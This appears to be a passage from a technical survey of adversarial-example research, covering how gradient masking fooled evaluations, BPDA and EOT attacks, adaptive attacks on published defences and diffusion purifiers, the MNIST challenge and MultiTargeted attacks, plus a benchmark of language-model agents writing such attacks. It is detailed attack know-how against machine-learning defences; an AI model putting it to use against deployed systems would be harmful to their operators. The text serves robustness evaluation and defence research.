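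Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attackers could not replace this step with the identity function, because one number goes in and ten come out, so their BPDA attack replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The designers' own attack had left the classifier with 50% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031, but BPDA left it with 1% at less than half that epsilon.

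With adversarial training added, the encoding kept 30% accuracy under the stronger attack, less than adversarial training achieves alone, because the designers had trained the network on examples from their own weaker attack. Their results had already suggested that this white-box attack was weak, since it left accuracy at 80% while examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

### Averaging over randomness

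A random defence gives a different gradient each time. Suppose four runs give 3, −1, 2 and 0 as the gradient for one pixel. An attacker who saw only the second run would move the pixel the wrong way, but the average, 1, has the right sign. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average at every step. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ before the classifier, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

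Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging ten gradients at each, reduced accuracy to 9% at an epsilon of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet image and padded it with zeros. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. An EOT attack did this by repeatedly sampling new patterns, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

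The attacker in these tests knows how the defence draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, like an encryption key. A fixed random vector added to every output would not count as a legitimate secret, because an attacker could work it out by comparing observed and expected outputs.

### Defences with long computations

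PixelDefend uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers thought attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradient would have to pass through a very long chain of computations. BPDA avoids computing the gradient through that chain, and it reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

Defense-GAN, the defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only in part, replaces the input with the closest image that its generator can produce. They first attacked it with reparameterisation, searching for adversarial examples only among images that the generator can already produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, so the adversarial examples they found show that the idea behind it gives no protection. The real system, however, searches imperfectly for the closest image and alters these images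 too. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images, and the defence's remaining accuracy came from the flaws in its search.

### Warning signs and a checklist

Masking often leaves traces in a defence's published results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one, which suggests that the iterated attack is stuck.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than a white-box attack.
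- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points within epsilon finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger epsilon does not increase the success rate.

Masking can also occur without any of these signs. Carlini and colleagues compiled a longer checklist from faults that had already invalidated published evaluations. Its main tests include:

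| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing | The original attack worked on only part of the system |
| Double the number of attack steps | The attack had not converged |
| Use attacks that differ in method | One flaw had stopped several near-identical attacks |
| Try attacks that see only the scores or only the final label | The gradients are misleading |
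| Average gradients over any randomness | The attack followed noise |
| Compare attacks image by image | An average hid images on which the weaker attack won |
| Remove parts of the defence in turn | A component adds no robustness |
| Run a new attack on a defence already known to be broken | The attack has a bug |

Designers should also report accuracy on clean images. If a defence can refuse to answer, they should show how many clean images it rejects at each setting. Releasing the code and the trained network also matters, because rebuilding the ICLR defences took Athalye and colleagues five times as long as evaluating them.

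Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on the list, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. Using the list also takes judgement about the defence being tested. For example, gradient-free attacks are a good test for gradient masking, but existing ones did poorly against randomised defences, so their failure there is weak evidence against masking.

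### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened or broke all of them, although designers had already tested nearly all of them this way. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

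In the table, figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity epsilon of about 8/255 unless the entry says otherwise.

| Defence and its idea | Earlier result | Under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All: keep only the largest activations | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd: detect logits that shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
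| Generative classifiers: model each class separately | above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform: compress the image first | over 75% with 55 MNIST pixels changed | median of 14.8 pixels needed |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss: train each class towards a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes: combine networks trained on different tasks | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity: train networks to differ on wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
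| EMPIR: vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency: compare transcripts of part and all of a recording | unlimited attack sometimes failed | always fooled; median change 46, against 41 undefended |
| Mixup inference: blend the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net: delete random pixels and rebuild the image | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
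| Asymmetrical adversarial training: one detector per class | 30% and 55% for two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength: detect by noise and attack steps | attacks succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, with no attacks detected |

The attackers used only existing technical tools. Against ensemble diversity, they began with the designers' own code. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three restarts lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. That attack lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to zero.

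The error-correcting defence showed one of the warning signs. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5, where no classifier can score above 10%. They nevertheless took the fall in accuracy as epsilon increased as evidence against gradient masking. Two logarithms in the code made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the unstable steps and using the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031 from 57% to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class in turn, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

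Asymmetrical adversarial training was first tested with an attack that used a poorly chosen loss function. The defence has one detector for each class, and in one version the class whose detector gives the highest score is the answer. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, even if the right class's score rose too. If the right class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, raising both by 4 improves the attack's loss from 3 to 7, but the answer is still right. Tramèr and colleagues, who had at first expected the defence to hold, instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to all the others. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images.

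Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when even a perfect search for its maximum can miss an adversarial example. Running the attack for more steps does not fix this, so the convergence tests on the checklist would not catch it. They also advise keeping attacks simple. For one of the detectors, the designers had used an attack that combined four loss terms, which made it hard to tell why it failed. The successful attack made an adversarial example that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original image until it passed both of the detector's tests.

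Some of the defences retained a little robustness. ME-Net's classifier kept at least 10% accuracy even without the preprocessing, which is unusual for a network trained without adversarial examples. Mixup inference added almost nothing to the 42.5% accuracy its underlying network already had.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

Later defences applied the idea behind PixelDefend with better generative models. DiffPure, introduced in 2022, uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure adds random noise to an incoming image to drown out any perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its gradient is hard to compute because the process is random and takes many steps.

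DiffPure's designers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Their attack used an approximate gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether attacks developed for adversarially trained networks were the right test. *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83% for DiffPure, using PGD with the full gradient and an average over many random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also computed exact gradients and found DiffPure and a related method, GDMP, less robust than their designers had claimed.

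Randomness in the purification also complicates the score. Many tests purified the final attacked image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. If an image fools the classifier on one purification in ten, the classifier passes this test 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that a single purification understates this risk, and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to an error.

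In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) kept that rule and corrected faults in how earlier tests had computed the gradient. For example, rounding in a widely used software library could make the diffusion model run at slightly different time steps on the forward and backward passes. With the corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.16% under Wang and colleagues' own attack, compared with 22.66% in the original implementation, and 17.19% under a standard attack. These tests used 256 CIFAR-10 images, an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255 and ten purifications.

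The 17.19% figure is not directly comparable with Athalye and colleagues' results for random defences. In some of their tests, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times, which favours the defence. Kassis and colleagues required only one error in ten, which favours the attacker. They also tested a stronger version of DiffPure that takes a majority vote over ten purified copies, and its accuracy under attack was 39.45%. DiffPure with voting therefore has some robustness under a norm bound, but far less than its designers first reported.

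The largest drops in accuracy in *DiffBreak* come from a different threat model. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily remove. The attack limits a perceptual distance instead of a norm. A neural network computes this distance to approximate how different two images look. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with majority voting over 128 copies. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier, accuracy was still only 0.78%. These results show how little a claim about L-infinity perturbations covers, though they do not refute such a claim.

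Masking has also persisted in later purifiers. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers reported about 92% accuracy, but their attack omitted the gradient through the guidance. Kassis and colleagues restored that gradient and measured accuracy under L-infinity attack at 2.73% to 4.3% when a single error counted as a failure, and at 25.78% to 27.73% by majority vote.

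*TARO* (2026) proposes a new defence and tests it against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, while the new defence remained substantially more robust. It also withstood examples transferred from one of the broken purifiers. However, the defence's own designers ran these tests, and transfer is a weak test, so an independent adaptive attack could still lower the results.

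### Language-model agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents, which are language models that can write and run code, can do this work on 75 defences. Of these, 51 are implementations from research papers, with their missing documentation and outdated libraries. The other 24 are published defences that were rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

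For each defence, an agent receives the source code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the limit. The limits are the usual L-infinity ones, with the same limit for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. An agent could meet this standard without breaking the defence completely, for example by leaving it with 40% accuracy.

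The agent first gets the defence to run on an image, then makes the computation differentiable. Next, it tries the fast gradient sign method to check that the gradient is useful, and then extends the method to an iterated attack.

In the final conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercise-style defences, which have tidy code, but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke nearly as many of the exercise-style defences (75%) but fewer than half as many of the real ones (13%).

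Carlini, Rando and colleagues report that in an earlier run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. It mounted a working one-step attack on 13 and an iterated attack on 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model they tested broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Masking was also a barrier, because the agent never found the right repair when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction.

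These results are from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so 37% is probably well below what current models could achieve.

### How much depends on the tester

One objection to adaptive attacks is that their results depend on the skill of whoever designs them, and the benchmark also gives a measure of this. Two models attacked the same 51 defences with the same goal, and one broke 13% while the other broke 30%. Human testers differ as well. DiffPure's reported accuracy fell from 70.64% to 45.83% without any change to the defence. If one defence scores 45% after a routine attack and another scores 37% after weeks of expert work, the second may well be more robust. Adaptive results are therefore a poor basis for ranking defences, and people who design defences have an incentive not to test their own too thoroughly.

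Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed test can replace adaptation, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they examined. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It could not run directly on many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

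Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy, so a poor attack within the threat model can make the defence look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

Knowing when to stop looking for a stronger attack is harder. For the defence that kept 37% accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of masking. They took all this as good evidence that their figure was close to the true accuracy, but acknowledged that without a proof it remains an empirical estimate.

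## The MNIST challenge model trained against L-infinity perturbations

Adversarial training held up in the ICLR tests that broke most other defences. The best-known network trained this way is an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues opened to public attack in 2017. That November, it classified 89.62% of test digits correctly under the organisers' strongest attack, at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3. By February 2019, the best public attack had lowered its accuracy to 88.42%.

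### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within epsilon:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. If the worst loss is close to zero for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses. This is what the paper means by a "guarantee". The training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum:

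1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within epsilon.
2. Run PGD against the current network. For MNIST this means 40 steps of 0.01.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and update the weights to reduce that loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch. Each image gets a new random start on every pass through the data, so restarts within a batch are unnecessary.

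Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although new weights may have a different worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Under those conditions, a small step that reduces the loss at the worst point also reduces the worst loss. Neither condition holds exactly here, because the network is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

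The two-pixel classifier from the PGD example can illustrate one update of adversarial training. Its score is $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$, and PGD moved the class A image $(0.6, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.6)$, where the score is $-0.2$ and the classifier is wrong. A gradient descent step on the loss at that point adds $0.55\times(0.5, 0.6)$ to the weights and 0.55 to the constant, both multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new score is about $3.14x_1-1.84x_2-0.23$. The original image now scores 0.74, and the worst perturbation allowed at an epsilon of 0.1 lowers this only to 0.24, so one update has made the classifier robust on this image. In real training, class B images move the weights in the opposite direction.

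### Why the network has to be large

A robust classifier has to assign the same label throughout a box around each image, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone does. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a small network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although the same designs were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached progressively lower adversarial loss.

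The attack used in training mattered as much as network size. A large MNIST network trained on fast gradient sign examples classified 99.9% of such examples correctly, but only 92.9% of clean images and none of the PGD examples. This one-step attack produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

The final MNIST network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Its clean accuracy is 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the same design after ordinary training. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy falls to 6.4% under a single fast gradient sign step of size 0.3.

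The results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker, and reducing the loss on adversarial training images did little to improve robustness on new images. At an epsilon of 8/255, making the network ten times wider cut the average adversarial training loss from 1.11 to 0.02 but raised test accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

### Testing the claim that PGD is the strongest first-order attack

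First-order attacks use the gradient of the loss but no higher derivatives. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds, and called PGD the "ultimate" first-order adversary. If they were right, a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand other first-order attacks. They compared this focus on first-order attacks with cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with limited computing time.

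Their main evidence was that the final losses from 100,000 random starts clustered together, which they checked on five images from each dataset. The maxima were about equally high but distinct. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, tested the conjecture with an attack that chooses its starting points more carefully. A gradient describes the loss at one point, so PGD can climb a small local peak and stop there. Their interval attack first computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole region. If the bounds on an output are $2x$ and $2x+3$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1, for example, their common slope of 2 gives the general trend, even if the output rises and falls in between. The attack works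 as follows:

1. Draw a small box around the current image and enlarge it until the bounds no longer rule out a wrong answer. The box stops growing at about half of epsilon, because the bounds become too loose over large regions.
2. Move the image along the slope of the bounds, staying within epsilon of the original.
3. After a set number of such moves, run ordinary PGD from the point reached.

Wang and colleagues picked two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. On both, PGD found no adversarial examples from 100,000 random starts, while the interval attack found more than 50,000 from the same starts. Tightly clustered losses are therefore not good evidence that an image is robust, since there can be far higher losses that PGD almost never reaches from random starts.

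Mądry and colleagues limited their conjecture to attackers who use only gradients of the loss. The interval attack also uses bounds computed from the weights, so this result does not fully refute the conjecture. But the attack's last stage is ordinary PGD, so PGD could reach the higher maxima from a better starting point. Mądry and colleagues had expected first-order methods to have trouble finding such maxima.

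The two images were also chosen because the attacks disagreed on them, so they don't show how often this happens. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, the interval attack raised the success rate from 39.2% to 56.2% on one fully connected MNIST network with adversarial training and from 34.4% to 44.4% on another, with the same running time for both attacks. On the public challenge network, they report a rise from 7.2% to 11.6%, but 7.2% is a weak baseline because the organisers' own PGD attack with 50 restarts had already succeeded on 10.4% of the digits.

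### The rules of the public challenge

MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) invited anyone to attack a network trained against L-infinity perturbations. Entrants submitted an altered version of all 10,000 MNIST test digits. They could change each pixel by up to 0.3, as long as its value stayed between 0 and 1. The organisers checked these limits, ran the network on the images, and sent back its prediction for each image and its overall accuracy.

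The first stage was a black-box contest. MadryLab released the training code, the architecture and a separately trained public network, but kept the target network's weights secret. It also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret file so anyone could later check that the organisers had not swapped the network. Entrants mostly used transfer attacks. The organisers' best opening entry reduced the target network's accuracy to 96.08%. Florian Tramèr lowered this to 93.54% with examples computed against three adversarially trained copies. The winning entry, AdvGAN, which uses a second network to generate the perturbations, lowered it to 92.76% in September 2017.

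MadryLab released the secret weights in October 2017 and opened a white-box table the next month. These are the main entries up to the interval attack:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Fast gradient sign method | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Attack on a logit difference, with a chosen target | 88.85% |
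| August 2018 | Distributionally adversarial attack | 88.79% |
| January 2019 | Interval attack, first entry | 88.59% |
| January 2019 | Distributionally adversarial attack, several settings merged | 88.56% |
| February 2019 | Interval attack, second entry | 88.42% |

Access to the weights made attacks more effective. The best black-box entry fooled the network on 724 digits, while the organisers' white-box PGD attack with restarts fooled it on 1,038. White-box entrants could also run the network offline, refine their attacks, and submit the worst image they had found for each digit.

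### The distributionally adversarial attack

PGD attacks each image separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack that alters a batch of 100 to 200 images together. In one version, the update for image $x_i$ in a batch of $M$ is

$$x_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla L(x_i)+\frac{c}{M}\sum_{j}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla L(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big).$$

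The function $K$ is larger for pairs of images that are more alike. The first term in the square brackets adds the gradients of similar images, and the second pushes the images in the batch apart. When the constant $c$ is zero, the method is ordinary PGD.

With 200 steps and 50 restarts, Zheng and colleagues measured the model's accuracy as 88.79% under their attack and 89.49% under PGD. Adding momentum to PGD, so that each step also depends on earlier gradients, gave 89.29%. They describe their method as maximising the loss over a whole distribution of images. The worst perturbation of one digit does not depend on any other digit, so linking the images can help only by improving the search for each perturbation.

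The advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, where a single run left 44.98% accuracy, compared with 45.09% for PGD. Zheng and colleagues suspected that a batch of images represents such varied data poorly. Gowal and colleagues give a more general reason why searches give different results on the MNIST network. They say its outputs are not smooth near the test images, so an attack needs many starting points to avoid poor local maxima.

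### What a fall of 1.2 points means

Better settings for PGD account for about half of the fall from 89.62% to 88.42%. Gowal and colleagues kept the organisers' budget of 100 steps and 50 restarts, tuned the other settings, and reached 89.03%. They also reached 88.21% with ordinary PGD, lower than the interval attack's figure, but used 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, or 360 times as many gradient steps. With enough random starts, ordinary PGD could therefore match the interval attack over the whole test set, even though 100,000 starts had failed on Wang and colleagues' two images.

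The 1.2-point drop is 120 digits out of 10,000. Many of the defences in the ICLR tests lost nearly all their accuracy to a single adapted attack, while this network lost little more than a point to several different methods over fifteen months. Later entries had lowered the score only to 88.00% by 2021. This is good evidence that the network's robust accuracy on these digits, for this norm and this epsilon, is not far below 88%.

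The table doesn't prove that the model is robust, because most of the attacks use gradient search and could all miss the same adversarial examples. As an estimate of accuracy on new digits, a score from 10,000 images has a sampling error of about 0.6 points either way. The differences between the last few entries are real on this test set but smaller than that error. The table also doesn't cover perturbations slightly larger than 0.3 or those measured in another norm.

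### Why 0.3 is lenient on MNIST

An epsilon of 0.3 sounds large, but MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels make it easier to withstand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a histogram of MNIST pixel values with two peaks, near 0 and near 1. A classifier can therefore round every pixel to black or white before it looks at the image, and lose little information. With a threshold at 0.5, rounding undoes most of what an attacker can do at 0.3:

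| Original pixel | Values the attacker can reach | Rounded original | Can the attack change the rounded value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.45 to 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.65 to 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 1 | No |

Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the rounding threshold of 0.5. These grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of strokes. Rounding helps the attacker there, because moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.51 turns it from black to white. The defence works because MNIST has few such pixels. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, rounding would cancel any change smaller than 0.5.

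Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that rounding the input gives nearly the same L-infinity robustness as Mądry and colleagues' training, and support this with measurements of a binarised network. A high robustness score at a perturbation limit of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise digits as people do.

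In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved robustness for some MNIST images with rounded pixel values, but found no substantial gain from rounding on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs. They attribute the difference to how well the pixel values separate into groups. Colour values spread over the whole range, so a classifier needs many levels to keep the picture recognisable, and many values then lie close to a boundary between levels.

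For example, eight evenly spaced levels are 1/7 apart, with seven boundaries between them. If the values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an attacker with an epsilon of 8/255 could push about 44% of them across a boundary. Each of those values would then change by 1/7, more than four times epsilon.

### Threshold filters in the trained network

Mądry and colleagues found something close to rounding when they examined their own MNIST networks. The first layer has 32 filters, but the adversarially trained networks used only three, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

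$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax-b)=\max(ax-b,\,0)$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness. Nobody had programmed this in. Both the public and the secret network learned it from adversarial training.

Take a filter with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$. A black pixel gives an output of 0, and it still does after an attacker raises it to 0.3. A white pixel is less well protected, because lowering it from 1 to 0.7 halves the output from 0.6 to 0.3. Two filters together can protect both ends. The combination

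$$\max(x-0.3,\,0)-\max(x-0.7,\,0)$$

is 0 for every pixel up to 0.3 and 0.4 for every pixel from 0.7 upwards, so no change of up to 0.3 to a black or white pixel affects it. These thresholds are invented, and Mądry and colleagues do not report that later layers combine the filters in this way, but it shows how a few thresholds can do the work of rounding.

This protection can end abruptly as epsilon grows. At an epsilon of 0.35, every black pixel can raise the combined output to 0.05 and every white pixel can lower it to 0.35, and hundreds of these small changes can add up. Mądry and colleagues measured a large drop in accuracy just above 0.3 and suggested that training had tuned the network's thresholds to the epsilon it used. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more smoothly as epsilon grew.

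Thresholds probably explain only part of the robustness. The trained networks also had sparser weights in the second layer and very uneven biases between the ten classes. The biases were perhaps uneven because some digits are easier to attack and the network learned to predict them less readily. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made them misclassify every test image.

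### What Mądry and colleagues claimed

The central claim of "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" was limited to one threat model, L-infinity perturbations with an epsilon of 0.3. Under that limit, the MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks Madry et al. had tried. They offered no proof that the images still classified correctly were robust to every allowed perturbation, and they published the network so that others could measure its robustness more accurately. They called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and wrote that better measures of visual similarity than the L-infinity limit were an important subject for future research.

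The first version of the paper also reported that the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" against L2 perturbations of length 4.5, although it had been trained only against L-infinity ones. Mądry and colleagues withdrew this claim in a revised version, after other researchers found that PGD greatly overestimated the network's L2 robustness. Under an attack that uses no gradients, the network was much more fragile, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

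They suspected that the threshold filters had masked the gradient. An L2 attacker may change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, which is enough to cross a threshold. But a filter that outputs 0 for every value up to 0.4 has zero gradient at a black pixel, so the gradient PGD follows does not reflect the effect of a larger change there.

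## Attacks that try several target classes in turn

PGD can fail on an image because it moves towards a poorly chosen target class. The usual remedy is to restart from another random point, but this can lead towards the same class again. Gowal and colleagues instead gave each restart a different incorrect class as its target. Their attack, MultiTargeted, lowered the measured accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks further than carefully tuned PGD did with the same number of gradient steps. On the MNIST challenge network, PGD did slightly better.

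### One run for each wrong class

An untargeted attack usually tries to increase either the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, or the margin loss,

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

where $y$ is the true class and $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold when there are more than two classes. Suppose that at one point the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes have 0.30 each. The answer is right and the loss is 0.92. At another point the true class has 0.45 and the wrong classes have 0.50 and 0.05. The answer is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the first point.

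MultiTargeted uses the margin over a single wrong class $t$:

$$L_t = z_t - z_y .$$

The attack runs as follows:

1. List all the wrong classes, or only the few with the highest logits on the original image.
2. Take the next class $t$ on the list and choose a random starting point within epsilon.
3. Take a set number of gradient steps that increase $L_t$, projecting back into the allowed set after each.
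4. Stop and record a success if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whether or not it is $t$.
5. Otherwise go back to step 2, starting the list again after the last class, until every class has had its share of restarts.

Because of step 4, the attack is untargeted, and its results bound robust accuracy directly. The number of gradient steps grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, 200 steps per restart and 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes, an image that resists the attack takes $200\times20\times9 = 36{,}000$ gradient steps. Carlini and Wagner's best-case attack also tries every wrong class, but it minimises the distance from the original image.

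### How ordinary PGD picks the wrong class

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a one-dimensional example, to which the numbers here are an invented fit. An image has one pixel, which the attacker may change by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The true class is 0, and the two wrong classes have

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.3\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.5 - 0.8\,\delta .$$

| $\delta$ | $z_1 - z_0$ | $z_2 - z_0$ | Margin loss |
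|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

Class 1 never overtakes the true class, but class 2 does once $\delta$ falls below −0.625. The margin loss depends on whichever of these two classes scores higher, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at 0. A PGD run that starts to the right of 0 climbs towards class 1 and stops at $\delta = 1$, where the classifier is still correct. A run that starts to the left reaches $\delta=-1$ and succeeds. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two starts succeeds with probability $1-0.5^2 = 75\%$.

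MultiTargeted uses one restart for each wrong class. The run for class 1 fails. The objective for class 2 increases linearly as $\delta$ decreases, so that run reaches $\delta=-1$ from any starting point and the attack always succeeds.

The input that maximises the margin loss is an adversarial example whenever one exists, but gradient steps may never reach it. In a harder version of the example, the side of the V that leads to success is so narrow that PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time. A single start then has about a 13% chance of success, and PGD would need 33 restarts to reach 99%, while MultiTargeted still needs two.

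### The guarantee for linear classifiers

The example generalises to any number of pixels and classes. Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with $C$ classes and a convex allowed set, MultiTargeted always finds an optimal perturbation within $C-1$ restarts. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The proof rests on swapping two maxima:

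$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t\neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_t - z_y).$$

The left side is the problem that PGD is used to solve with the margin loss. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, like the V above, and can have several separate local maxima on the edge of the allowed set. On the right side, each inner problem involves only one linear function. Any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also its global maximum, so gradient ascent finds it from any start. One run per wrong class is therefore enough to find the overall maximum. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the two attacks are identical.

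The usual L-infinity threat model meets the convexity condition because its allowed set is a box clipped to valid pixel values. An L0 limit does not, because the midpoint between two one-pixel changes can change two pixels. Without convexity, the guarantee fails even for a linear classifier. Gowal and colleagues drew a two-pixel example in which the margin loss succeeds from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. Moving the image slightly reversed the result.

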